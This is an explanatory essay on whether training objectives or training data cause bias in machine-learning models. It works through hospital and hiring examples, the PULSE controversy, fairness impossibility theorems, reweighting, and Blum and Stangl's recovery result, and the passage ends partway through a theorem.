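# Do training objectives or training data cause the biases of machine-learning models?

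## What training objectives, training data and bias are, and how the dispute arose

Machine learning means fitting a model to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. The examples are the training data. The training objective is the quantity that fitting minimises or maximises, either a loss, which adds up errors, or a reward, which adds up successes. Such models help screen job applicants, grade exams, read medical scans and answer questions, and researchers have repeatedly found that they serve some groups of people worse than others. Many engineers attribute this to the data. Others hold that the objective and the designers' other choices are partly responsible. The first group would collect different data, while the second would optimise a different objective.

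### A model that predicts disease from a blood test

Suppose a hospital wants to predict a disease from one blood marker, which is either high or low. The marker is the model's input, called a feature. Each past patient's record also has a label, 1 for ill and 0 for healthy, which the model has to predict from the feature. Among 500 past patients with a high marker, 300 were ill.

The best number for the model to give patients with a high marker depends on the loss. Squared error gives each patient a penalty of (*y* − *p*)², where *y* is the label and *p* is the model's answer. The average penalty over these patients is 0.6(1 − *p*)² + 0.4*p*², which is smallest at *p* = 0.6, the true share of ill patients. Absolute error uses the distance between *y* and *p* as the penalty, so the average is 0.6(1 − *p*) + 0.4*p*, which is smallest at *p* = 1. The best answer for the same 500 patients is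 therefore a 60% risk under squared error and a 100% risk under absolute error. The best-scoring answer is called the optimum of the objective, whether or not training reaches it. If the hospital needs a yes or a no and counts every wrong decision as one error, the optimum is to flag each patient whose risk is above 50%.

A loss compares the model's answer with a recorded label, while a reward scores the model's action and needs no record of the right answer. For example, a system that orders treatment might gain ten points for treating an ill patient and lose one for treating a healthy patient. The system gets results only for the patients it treated, so a model trained on a reward partly produces its own training data.

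### Three standards for calling a model biased

In statistics, bias means systematic error. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski (2023), in *A survey on bias in machine learning research*, use the term strictly in this sense, so they don't count a real difference between two populations as bias, however unfair it may be. This standard compares a model with the true state of the world, which requires specifying the quantity being measured. The Gradient's *What does it really mean for an algorithm to be biased?* points out that an SAT score is an unbiased measure of how well someone takes the SAT but may be a biased measure of how well they will do at college.

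Another standard compares the model with its training data. If the model shows an association more strongly than the data do, researchers call this bias amplification. The remaining standard compares groups of people and includes several rival definitions of fairness.

A single set of counts can show that the standards differ. In this example, the hospital has two groups of 1,000 patients with accurate labels, and it flags everyone with a high marker.

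| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients (base rate) | 300 (30%) | 150 (15%) |
| High marker, ill: correctly flagged | 240 | 60 |
| High marker, healthy: false alarm | 160 | 40 |
| Low marker, ill: missed | 60 | 90 |
| Low marker, healthy: correctly cleared | 540 | 810 |
| Share of all patients flagged | 40% | 10% |
| True positive rate (share of the ill flagged) | 80% | 40% |
| False positive rate (share of the healthy flagged) | 23% | 5% |

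The model gives a risk of 60% for a high marker and 10% for a low one, and both figures are correct in both groups. It is therefore calibrated by group, which means that in every group, people with a given predicted risk turn out to be ill at that rate. The model fails equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates, because it finds four in five of the ill people in group A and two in five in group B. It also fails equalised odds, which requires equal false positive rates as well. Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, requires equal shares of positive decisions, and the model fails this too because the shares are 40% in group A and 10% in group B.

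The predicted risks meet the other two standards because they are correct and average 30% in group A and 15% in group B, as the labels do. The hospital's decisions amplify this difference. Illness is twice as common in group A as in group B, but the hospital flags four times as many people in group A as in group B. No label is wrong, and the amplification comes entirely from turning each risk into a yes or no.

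The opposite failure occurs if doctors overlook half the illness in group B, so that the records show a 30% risk for patients with a high marker when the true risk is 60%. A model that also has the group as a feature will learn the 30% figure. It matches its training data perfectly and amplifies no bias, but it predicts only half the true risk. The model will still appear well calibrated in an audit that uses the same records.

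The records alone cannot establish whether a gap in them is real or an artefact. The Gradient explains a 2016 framework in which Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian identify two assumptions people make about this. The first, "what you see is what you get", is that the recorded data fairly reflect the underlying quality. The second, "we're all equal", is that the groups do not differ in that quality, so any recorded difference is an error of observation. A reader who makes the first assumption will take the 30% and 15% in the table as facts about a disease, while one who makes the second will suspect that the doctors made errors. Much of the dispute over data and objectives arises because people measure bias by different standards or make different assumptions about the labels.

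### The PULSE exchange

The dispute reached a wide public in June 2020 through *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020), a method that turns a small, blocky picture of a face into a sharp one. The problem has no single right answer, because many sharp faces shrink to the same blocky picture. Earlier methods minimised squared error pixel by pixel. Menon and colleagues show that the optimum for this objective is a blurry average of all the realistic faces that shrink to the input, with common faces weighing more than rare ones. PULSE instead searches the output of StyleGAN, an existing generator of realistic faces, until it finds one that shrinks to the input. Any such face satisfies the search objective, which does not favour one that resembles the person in the photograph.

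On 20 June a Twitter user posted the result for a pixelated image of Barack Obama, which was the face of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, explained, "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He wrote that StyleGAN had learned from Flickr photographs of mostly white people, and that the exact same system trained on a dataset from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, then technical co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, was tired of that framing. "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias," she answered, in a thread that Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* (2020) recounts. Much of the argument over the following week was about manners and who had failed to listen to whom. LeCun wrote that he was sorry the way he had communicated "became the story". Gebru replied that he had not owned up to the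 actual problem, and a few days later he left Twitter.

The technical part of the exchange, which The Gradient collected tweet by tweet, has held up better. LeCun said he had been referring only to this one system. He listed five causes of societal bias in machine learning: the data, the features, the model's architecture, the objective function and the way people deploy the model. He argued that features were a main cause when engineers designed them by hand, but that deep networks now learn their own features from raw inputs, "which leaves the data" as the primary source. He proposed showing the network every category of example equally often during training.

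Yoav Goldberg, a language-processing researcher, objected that systems can amplify a small bias in the data. El Mahdi El Mhamdi argued that a model trained on the whole American population with squared error would make almost everyone look white, while one trained with absolute error might make more people look black. He offered no experiment, and the blood-test arithmetic hardly supports his example, since absolute error gave exactly the majority's value while squared error gave a value shifted slightly toward the minority's. His general point still holds, because the loss does change the optimum. Alex Rubinsteyn objected that equalising the categories is "also an algorithmic choice". This is literally true, because copying each group B patient three times into the data gives the same sum to minimise as leaving the data alone and multiplying that patient's loss by three.

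Menon and colleagues, who created PULSE, first wrote that its bias was probably inherited from StyleGAN's dataset, though other factors were possible, according to a Verge report in the AI Incident Database. They then tested some of those factors. Searching different regions of StyleGAN's inputs seemed to make no difference, and neither did restarting the search from many random points. The search succeeded for 79.2% of Black faces, 83.4% of white faces and 90.2% of Latino faces, a pattern that does not fit the bias they were trying to explain. The remaining candidate was StyleGAN itself, and in an earlier analysis that they cite, 72.6% of the faces it generated were white. This places the fault in the generator but does not show how much of it came from the data and how much from the objective, since both shape a generator. They mention that generators of this type are prone to mode collapse,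 in which a few kinds of output crowd out others that are as good, and that this may have made an imbalance in the dataset worse.

A later experiment, reported in *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods* (Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues, 2024), comes close to the one LeCun had imagined. The researchers trained PULSE and four other sharpening methods twice, once on about 87,000 faces spread roughly evenly over seven racial categories and once on a subset of about 20,000, more than 80% of them white. A classifier then judged whether each sharpened test face had kept the race of the original. For DDRM, a diffusion-based method, the share of mismatches was 68% after training on the skewed set and 36% after training on the balanced one. For PULSE it was 65% and 59%. The researchers also tested inputs too blurred to hold any information about race. PULSE turned almost all of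 these into white faces after the skewed training, but after the balanced training it produced no white faces, and nearly all came out as Southeast Asian or Latino.

So LeCun was right that different training data would produce different faces, but if he thought balanced data would produce balanced faces, he was wrong. The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of the wider dispute. The balanced set was also four times larger, so some of the improvement may come from size. PULSE also differs from DDRM in architecture and search procedure as well as in objective, so the experiment does not show that the objective caused PULSE's remaining skew.

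### The case against "a data problem"

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google Brain, gave the fullest early statement of the opposing view in *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”* (2021). She argues against the belief that a model merely reflects its dataset, partly on practical grounds. Repairing the data requires knowing in advance which sensitive attributes cause the problem, and having complete labels for those attributes and for everything that can stand in for them. This is rarely possible with large collections of images or text. People also disagree about racial categories and often regard questions about them as intrusive.

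The other part concerns what a model does with imperfect data. Standard losses measure accuracy but not fairness, robustness or privacy. Hooker compares training to building a house from a fixed stock of bricks, where a bigger living room means smaller rooms elsewhere. Real datasets have a few common kinds of example and many rare ones, and a model with limited capacity does worse on the rare ones. She notes that adding noise to protect privacy, compressing a model, and even changing the learning rate or the length of training can shift errors onto rare examples. If those examples belong to a protected group, the technical decision becomes a fairness problem. She also thinks the view that only data causes bias is convenient for people who design models, because it makes other people responsible for fixing it.

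Hooker's essay establishes less about training objectives than its title might suggest. Most of its evidence concerns compression, privacy and training settings, with the loss unchanged. In every case, the harm depends on a group being underrepresented in the data. Hooker explicitly argues that overall harm results from the interaction of data and model design. She also classifies reweighting as a repair to the data, whereas Rubinsteyn had called it algorithmic.

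The philosopher Catherine Stinson (2022) argues in *Fuck the Algorithm*, a manuscript posted online in 2025, that an algorithm can be biased even when nothing is wrong with the data. The title is a chant of British students whose exam grades an algorithm had lowered in 2020. Stinson thinks much of the confusion comes from failing to separate where in a system the bias is from who is to blame for it. A team with good intentions can build a biased model, and a skewed dataset does not show that its collectors were careless. She finds cases of bias at each of five stages: problem selection, data collection, algorithm design, model building and use.

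Her everyday example is alphabetical order. School boards around Toronto assigned pupils to online classes by surname and then ran short of teachers, so children at the end of the alphabet started two weeks late. Most of those whose surnames began with Z were Chinese-Canadian. The list of names contained no errors, so correcting the data could not have prevented the delay.

The example nearest to machine learning is *k*-means, a standard method that sorts points into *k* clusters by minimising their total distance from the cluster centres. Stinson takes the case from Ghadiri, Samadi and Vempala. When *k*-means looks for two clusters in data with one large, spread-out group and one small group far away, it puts both centres inside the large group, because that group's many points dominate the total. With a modified objective, each group gets its own centre. This is her strongest case, because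 only the objective changes. The exam grades are harder to classify. Stinson blames the model, which tied each pupil to the school's past results, but those results were also the data.

A defender of LeCun could accept all this and reply that such cases are rare compared with skewed datasets. A proof that such cases are possible does not rebut that reply, because it doesn't show how common they are.

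### What would count as an answer

One can test whether the objective or the data affects a bias by changing one, holding the other fixed, and seeing whether the bias changes. In the blood-test example, both can change it. If the 2,000 patients stay the same but the objective weights a missed illness ten times as heavily as a false alarm, the optimal model flags everyone whose risk is above one in eleven. This includes patients with a low marker, whose risk is 10%, so every patient is flagged. The 40-point gap in true positive rates closes, but there are 1,550 false alarms. If the objective instead stays as it was but the records miss half the illness in group B, a model that has the group as a feature estimates a 30% risk for group B patients with a high marker. That is below the 50% cut-off, so the hospital flags nobody in group B, and the gap doubles to 80 points. These calculations show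 what is possible, but experiments are needed to measure how much each factor changes the bias of real models.

The test cannot separate training data from training objectives when the label changes. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) follows a common division, with labelling under data-driven bias and optimisation objectives under design-driven bias. Yet a dataset, as the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2021) puts it, is "an integral part of the problem formulation". If the hospital replaces "ill" with "cost more than average to treat", the sort of proxy label a widely used American health-care algorithm relied on, the patients and the formula for the loss stay the same, but one column of the data changes, and so does what the model learns to predict. An experiment that swaps labels therefore changes both factors at once, so its result does not clearly support either side.

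## Mathematical results: what an objective asks for when the data are accurate

A model's answers depend on its loss even when every label is correct and the data are unlimited. The arithmetic of the blood-test example applies to any data. It shows which biases an objective can produce from accurate records and which remain under any objective.

### What common losses reward

The answer with the lowest average squared error is the mean of the labels, because the slope of the average squared error is zero only there. The answer with the lowest average absolute error is the median. Raising the answer slightly brings it closer to every label above it and further from every label below it, so the total error stops falling once equal numbers of labels lie on each side. For labels of 1 and 0, the mean is the share of ones and the median is the more common label, which is why the hospital's two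 losses gave 60% and 100%.

Many classifiers train on log loss, also known as cross-entropy. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the outcome that occurred, so a confident mistake gets a large penalty. If 60% of cases are positive and the model always predicts *p*, the average penalty is −0.6 log *p* − 0.4 log(1 − *p*). This is smallest when 0.6/*p* = 0.4/(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 0.6. Statisticians call a loss proper if predicting the true probability minimizes the average penalty. Log loss and squared error are both proper.

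An objective that counts errors has a different optimum for the same cases. A model that always answers "positive" is wrong in 40% of them. A model that answers "positive" in a random 60% of cases, matching the proportions in the data, is wrong in 48% (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6). The optimum is therefore to give the majority answer every time, which removes negative answers from the output and amplifies bias even though the data are accurate, as in the hospital's yes-or-no decisions.

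A simulation in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that the ranking of forecasters can depend on the error measure. Three forecasters predict the daily value of a volatile asset. A statistician knows the process and always gives the true mean, an optimist always says 5, and a pessimist always says 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the statistician has the lowest squared error, 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist has a slightly lower absolute error than the statistician, 0.96 against 0.97. The values are so skewed that their median is less than half their mean, and a forecaster who gave the median would have an absolute error of 0.86.

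When outcomes are skewed, the choice of loss function can create a bias between groups. Suppose everyone in group A costs a hospital 10 a year, while in group B nine people in ten cost 5 and the tenth costs 55. The mean is 10 in both groups. A model that minimises squared error predicts 10 for both, while one that minimises absolute error predicts 10 for group A and 5 for group B. If the hospital set budgets with the second model, it would give group B half of what its care costs, even though every record is accurate.

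Some quantities are not the optimum of any such loss. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) lists the variance as one of these, whereas the mean and quantiles can be optimal. An answer that is best for each of two populations must also be best for their mixture. The variance fails this condition because it is 0 in a population where everyone has the value 0 and in one where everyone has the value 1, but 0.25 in an equal mixture of the two.

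### Five conditions for an unbiased optimum

A model is "unbiased" here if it gives every patient the true risk for people in the same group with the same features. An objective has an unbiased optimum, and training can find it, if five conditions hold. The table shows what happens in the hospital example when one of them fails, for patients in group B with a high marker, whose true risk is 60%.

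| Condition | An example of its failure | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| The label is the quantity of interest | Doctors overlook half the illness in group B | 30% |
| The sample represents the population | Half the healthy patients with a high marker never enter the records | 75% |
| The loss rewards true probabilities | The hospital minimises absolute error | 100% |
| The model class is rich enough | The model must give all 2,000 patients the same number | 22.5% |
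| There are enough data | The records hold only 25 such patients | Within 10 points of 60% about two times in three |

Labels can be inaccurate wherever institutions record only what they notice. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) studies tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, but the records contain only detected offences. She cites FBI figures that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch a larger share of offenders in one group than in another, a model can predict the recorded outcome perfectly and still misjudge who reoffends.

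The unrepresentative sample in the table distorts the risks because a patient's chance of entering the records depends on the outcome. If a sample only has too few people from group B, and its labels are accurate, the risk within each group is unchanged. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) treats such underrepresentation as a separate problem that calls for weighting groups instead of labels. With enough data, a rich model that has the group as a feature will learn the same risks whether group B makes up 10% of the sample or half of it.

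The overall error can still be misleading because it depends on each group's share of the population. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) shows that, for a fixed model, the change in overall error depends on how far those shares move and how much the groups' errors differ. For example, a model that errs on 10% of group A and 30% of group B has an overall error rate of 12% where one person in ten belongs to group B, and 20% where half do.

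People easily overlook the condition on the model class. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that minimising log loss does not always make logistic regression well calibrated, although the user guide of scikit-learn, a popular software library, gives this as the reason for its good calibration. With one feature, logistic regression can only fit an S-shaped curve. In the paper's example, half the cases are negative, with feature values spread evenly from −3 to 1, and half are positive, with values spread evenly from −1 to 3. The true risk is therefore 0% below −1, 50% in the overlap and 100% above 1, but the best S-shaped curve rises from about 19% to about 81% across the overlap. If one group clusters at the bottom of the overlap and another at the top, the model will give them very different risks, although half the people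 in each are positive.

Błasiok and colleagues also prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its scores, meaning a rule that replaces each score with another, can lower a strictly proper loss, which is one that only the true probability minimises. For example, if half of the people given a risk of 40% turn out positive, changing their score to 50% lowers the loss. A deep network can learn many such relabellings with a few extra layers, which may explain why recent large models are often well calibrated. This criterion concerns the whole population. Calibration by group requires that no relabelling lower the loss even when it differs between groups, so the features must reveal the group wherever the group matters.

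Meeting all five conditions does not equalise error rates. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split the gap between two groups' error rates into three parts. The first comes from a model class that suits one group better, and the second from unstable estimates, for example when a group has few records. The third, which they call noise, comes from errors that even the best prediction from the available features makes. The hospital's rule errs on 22% of group A and 13% of group B. The whole difference is noise, because no other rule that uses the marker makes fewer mistakes in either group. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, equalising their error rates requires measuring additional features or departing from the best predictions.

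Noise also affects who gets selected. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) reports that groups whose outcomes are harder to predict tend to receive less extreme scores. Suppose 30% of each group is ill. In group A, a test puts a quarter of people at 90% risk and the rest at 10%. In group B, the test is uninformative, so everyone is put at 30%. A cut-off of 50% then selects a quarter of group A and nobody in group B. Since the scores are correct and the base rates are equal, the difference comes from how informative the test is, and group B needs a better one.

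### Ordinary training favours calibration over equal error rates

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, study models trained without a fairness constraint. They compare a model with the best possible predictor, which gives each person the true risk for their features and group. The model's excess risk is its loss minus that predictor's loss. Its calibration gap is the average distance between a predicted risk and the actual rate among people in the same group with that prediction. They prove that the gap is at most 4√(excess risk/κ), where κ is 1 for squared error and a different constant for log loss.

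For squared error, the excess risk is the average squared distance between the model's predictions and the true risks. The calibration gap averages the same distances after overestimates and underestimates have partly cancelled out, so it cannot exceed the average distance, which in turn cannot exceed the square root of the excess risk. A model whose squared error is within 0.0001 of the best possible therefore has a calibration gap of at most one percentage point, even if its designers did not aim for calibration.

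The guarantee is uninformative if the excess risk is large. Liu and colleagues divide the excess squared error into a part that shrinks with more data, a part that shrinks with a richer model class, and a part that only knowledge of the group can remove. If equal numbers of patients in groups A and B had a high marker, and it meant a 60% risk in A and 30% in B, a model that could not tell the groups apart would predict 45% for both, however much data it was trained on. The guarantee is also weaker for small groups. In the worst case the gap is at least of the order of 1/√(*pn*), where *n* is the number of training examples and *p* is the smaller group's share of them, so for a group that makes up 1% of the sample it can be ten times larger than the total sample size alone would suggest.

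By contrast, better training does not generally equalize error rates. Liu and colleagues define the separation gap as the average distance, among people with the same outcome, between a group's mean score and everyone's mean score. They prove that this gap is at least *C* × *Q* − 2√(excess risk/κ), where *Q* is the average distance of the groups' base rates from the overall rate and *C* is the share of the label's variance that the features and the group leave unexplained. In the hospital, *Q* is 7.5 points and *C* is 0.73, so the optimal model's gap must be at least 5.5 points, and it is exactly that. Ill patients have a mean predicted risk of 50% in group A and 30% in group B, and healthy patients have 21% and 12%. Better training only shrinks the term that the formula subtracts, so it cannot close the gap.

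Experiments by Liu and colleagues are consistent with this. They trained logistic regression on 80% of the census records of 48,842 people to predict who earned more than $50,000. For both gender and race, the groups' confidence intervals for the share who actually earned that much overlapped in every tenth of the score range, even when the model did not have gender or race as a feature. Overlapping intervals could hide modest gaps, so the trends are stronger evidence. As the training set grew, a measure closely related to the calibration gap fell, and for race it approached zero, while the separation gap did not fall. Liu and colleagues conclude that calibration by group is a suitable standard of fairness only for someone who expects ordinary training with enough data to be fair.

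### Why no objective satisfies every standard

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that no objective can deliver both calibration and equal errors, except in two special cases. They require calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people whose true outcome is positive, and the same average score in both groups for people whose true outcome is negative. All three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

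To prove this, let *b* be a group's base rate, *x* the average score of its negative members and *y* the average score of its positive members. If the scores are calibrated, the group's average score equals its base rate, so (1 − *b*)*x* + *by* = *b*. This rearranges to *x*/(1 − *y*) = *b*/(1 − *b*). The other two requirements make *x* and *y* the same in both groups, so the base rates must be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where *x* = 0 and *y* = 1 and the division is impossible. If scores come close to meeting all three requirements, either the base rates must be nearly equal or the predictions must be nearly perfect. These results don't depend on how the scores are produced, so they also apply to scores that a judge or doctor assigns by hand.

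Chouldechova proves the corresponding result for yes-or-no decisions, in response to a public argument over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups. Its measure was the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flagged people who turn out positive. Chouldechova relates this to the base rate *p*, the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR, the share of positive people whom the tool misses):

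FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from counting. In a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 50%, a tool with a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 flags 350 of the 500 positive people. They make up 70% of everyone it flags, so there must be 150 false alarms among the 500 negative people, a rate of 30%. In another group of 1,000 with a base rate of 30%, a tool with the same PPV and FNR flags 210 of the 300 positive people and raises 90 false alarms among the 700 negative people, a rate of about 13%.

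Chouldechova used data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, in which 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were recorded as reoffending. If PPVs and FNRs were equal across the two groups, this difference alone would make the FPR 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was higher because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who reoffended. ProPublica and Northpointe were each right about their own measure, and no recalculation of the scores could have satisfied both measures.

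Designers can still choose which measure to give up. If they held the PPV for Black defendants at the white level of 0.59 and lowered the FPR for Black defendants to the white level, the tool would miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend. Chouldechova thinks it may be better, at least in some cases, to let the PPVs differ, for example by using a separate cut-off for each group. The hospital also let the PPVs differ when it flagged everyone. This made both error rates equal across the groups, but flagged patients had a 30% risk in group A and a 15% risk in group B. When the records are accurate, unequal base rates and imperfect prediction cause the conflict, and the objective only affects which standard fails.

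### One number for two groups

Other group-level biases arise because one model is used for everyone, and the objective matters more for these. In the simplest case, the model predicts the same number, *m*, for everyone. Nine-tenths of people belong to a group whose outcomes average 10, and one-tenth to a group whose outcomes average 20, with the same spread around the average in both groups.

The average squared error is 0.9(*m* − 10)² + 0.1(*m* − 20)² plus a constant for the spread. Its minimum is at the overall mean, 11, which is 1 away from the large group's mean and 9 away from the small group's. If the designers instead minimise the error of whichever group is worse off, the optimum is 15, because any other number lies further from one of the two means. If they keep squared error but balance the data so that half the examples come from each group, the optimum is the mean of 10 and 20,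 which is also 15. Changing the objective and changing the data therefore produce the same model. Either change raises the average squared distance from the group means in the original population from 9 to 25 and lowers the small group's from 81 to 25.

Balancing the data and minimising the worse group's error give the same prediction only because the two groups' outcomes have equal variance. If the small group's variance is 40 higher than the large group's, minimising the worse group's error gives 17, while balanced data still give 15. Squared error would also give 17 if the small group had 70% of the weight. Minimising the worse group's error therefore amounts to reweighting, with weights that depend on how hard each group is to predict. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) cites research with learned weights that also found exact balance between groups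 can be suboptimal.

If the model could give each group its own number, every objective in this example would give 10 and 20, whatever the groups' shares of the data. The bias against the small group requires unequal shares, an objective that averages over people, and a model that cannot tell the groups apart. Removing any one of these changes the bias.

### Why reweighting a loss equals changing the data

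Balanced data and a changed objective match because weighting groups' losses is equivalent to changing the groups' shares of the training data. Suppose two groups make up shares π₁ and π₂ of the data, and a model has average losses *L*₁ and *L*₂ on them. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, minimises π₁*L*₁ + π₂*L*₂. Multiplying the groups' losses by weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ changes this to *w*₁π₁*L*₁ + *w*₂π₂*L*₂. Dividing by the constant *Z* = *w*₁π₁ + *w*₂π₂, which does not affect which model is best, gives the ordinary average loss on data in which the groups have shares *w*₁π₁/*Z* and *w*₂π₂/*Z*.

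To give each group a chosen share, designers weight it by the new share divided by the old one, as *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) does. Balancing the 90/10 example takes a weight of 5/9 (0.5/0.9) for the large group and 5 (0.5/0.1) for the small one. The proof requires no assumptions about the loss or the model, so it applies to a neural network as well as to a single number.

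Correcting either the lopsided data or the equal weighting of people changes the 11 to 15, so neither can be singled out as the cause. The algebra likewise supports both Hooker and Rubinsteyn, who classified reweighting differently.

Gneiting proves a version in which the weight depends on the outcome. The optimum is then correct for the population that the weights create, and that population may not exist. If the hospital trains on log loss and counts each ill patient ten times, the model predicts 94% for patients with a 60% risk and 53% for patients with a 10% risk. Both predictions are above a 50% cut-off, so the hospital flags everyone, as it did when the cut-off was one in eleven. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* gives a theorem for how far to change the share of negative examples to get the decisions that unequal costs require. Maloof (2003), in *Learning when data sets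 are imbalanced and when costs are unequal*, found that resampling, moving the cut-off and adjusting the costs all produced classifiers on the same curve of true against false positive rates.

When the original data are accurate, reweighting can therefore make correct predictions wrong. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) examines a common scheme by Kamiran and Calders, whose weights remove the association between group and outcome from the training data. In the hospital example, the weighted data have 22.5% of each group ill. A patient with a high marker then gets a predicted risk of 50% in group A and 71% in group B, although the true risk is 60% in both. The weights move each group's base rate to the overall rate, which is closer to the larger group's own rate, so the smaller group's predictions change more. In the paper's experiments, the scheme cut the predicted odds for the group with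 the higher base rate by about 23% when that group was the minority and 7% when it was the majority. As a result, the models missed a larger share of positive cases.

The equivalence holds at the optimum, which training on a limited sample may not reach. Giving more weight to a small group's records adds no information about that group. If 100 of 1,000 records come from the small group, an average reweighted to count both groups equally is as noisy as an average over 360 records split evenly between them. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* describes a compromise that moves the weights part of the way back towards equal weight for every record, which reduces the noise but allows some bias.

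Reweighting and resampling can also lead training to different models. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (2020) analyses a loss with two low points. The average training step is the same under both methods, but reweighting occasionally produces very large steps, which can move the model from the better low point to the worse one. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective*, prefer reweighting, which often did better than resampling in their image experiments once they had rescaled the weights. They attribute this to the loss of variety when resampling constantly repeats a few examples.

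For large neural networks, weights may make no lasting difference. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) reports that weights had a significant effect early in training, but after enough training, even networks with weight ratios of 256 to 1 were mostly indistinguishable from unweighted ones. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same result from a smaller set of repeat experiments. A network that fits every training example almost perfectly has a loss near zero in every group, so multiplying one group's loss by five changes very little. Adding a penalty on large parameters partly restored the effect, because the penalty keeps a network from fitting everything, so it has to compromise again.

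## Mathematical results: what an objective can repair when the data are distorted

A model that fits distorted records as closely as possible will usually reproduce the distortion. A constraint on the objective can sometimes prevent this, although it makes the model fit the records less well. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that for some distortions, training with an equal opportunity constraint recovers the most accurate rule. Under those distortions, an employer or lender who cared only about accuracy would have a reason to impose a fairness constraint.

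### How distorted records can make a model reject a whole group

Suppose an employer wants to predict which applicants will be good workers. Groups A and B each have 1,800 applicants, half of whom would do well. The best classifier, meaning the rule with the lowest error rate on the true outcomes, accepts the half of each group with the more promising CVs. In each group, it misjudges a third of the applicants it accepts and a third of those it rejects. Blum and Stangl write η for this error rate. What makes a CV promising may differ between the groups. If it didn't, the employer could learn the rule from group A alone.

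Group A's records are accurate, but group B's show too few good workers. Some good workers may be missing because they took other jobs, or a prejudiced manager may have rated some of them as poor. The table gives group B's records in each case.

| Group B | Accurate records | Two-thirds of good workers missing | One-third of good workers mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promising half: good, poor | 600, 300 | 200, 300 | 400, 500 |
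| Other half: good, poor | 300, 600 | 100, 600 | 200, 700 |
| Best classifier's true positive rate | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Best classifier's false positive rate | 33% | 33% | 42% |
| Share the best classifier accepts | 50% | 42% | 50% |

With two-thirds of the good workers missing from the data, the number of good workers in the promising half falls from 600 to 200, while the number of poor ones stays at 300. Rejecting the promising half now produces 200 errors, and accepting it produces 300. The lowest-error rule already rejected the other half, so it now rejects everyone in group B. Mislabelling a third of the good workers as poor has the same effect, because the promising half then appears to have 400 good workers and 500 poor ones.

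The same comparison gives the thresholds at which the model rejects everyone in group B. If a share β of the positives stays in the records, the promising half has (1 − η)β positives for every η negatives, so the model rejects everyone when β is below η/(1 − η), which is one half here. If labellers mislabel a share ν of the positives as negatives, the promising half has (1 − η)(1 − ν) positives for every η + (1 − η)ν negatives, so the model rejects everyone when ν exceeds (1 − 2η)/(2(1 − η)), which is one quarter here. Milder distortions lower the predicted probabilities but don't change the decisions.

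### How equal opportunity recovers the best classifier

Now suppose the employer still minimises errors on the records but requires equal true positive rates in the two groups. The best classifier meets this requirement even on the distorted records, accepting two-thirds of the good workers in each group (600 of 900 in group A and 200 of the 300 who remain in group B's records). The rates match because good workers went missing from group B's records regardless of their CVs, so those who remain are a representative sample.

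A model that rejects everyone in group B has a true positive rate of zero there, so the constraint forces it to reject all the good workers in group A as well. On the records with missing workers, the best classifier makes 600 errors in group A and 400 in group B, a total of 1,000, while rejecting everyone makes 900 and 300, a total of 1,200. Without the constraint, the employer could keep the best rule for group A and reject all of group B, for only 900 errors. The constraint prevents this because rejecting all of group B would also add errors on group A's accurate records. The constraint would fail if group B were more than three times the size of group A, because rejecting everyone would then save more errors in B than it added in A.

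The general theorem covers any mixture of missing and mislabelled examples. Let *r* be group B's share of the population, β₊ and β₋ the shares of its positive and negative examples that stay in the records, and ν the share of the remaining positives that labellers turn into negatives. The best classifier must accept the same share of each group and have the same error rate η, below one half, with its errors spread evenly over all applicants. Given unlimited data, minimising errors on the biased records subject to equal opportunity on those records then yields the best classifier for the true data if

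(1 − *r*)(1 − 2η) + *r*[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

and

(1 − *r*)(1 − 2η) + *r*[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0.

The first inequality means that the best classifier makes fewer errors on the records than rejecting everyone would, and the second means that it makes fewer than accepting everyone would. In the example with missing workers, the first expression is 1/6 − 1/18 = 1/9.

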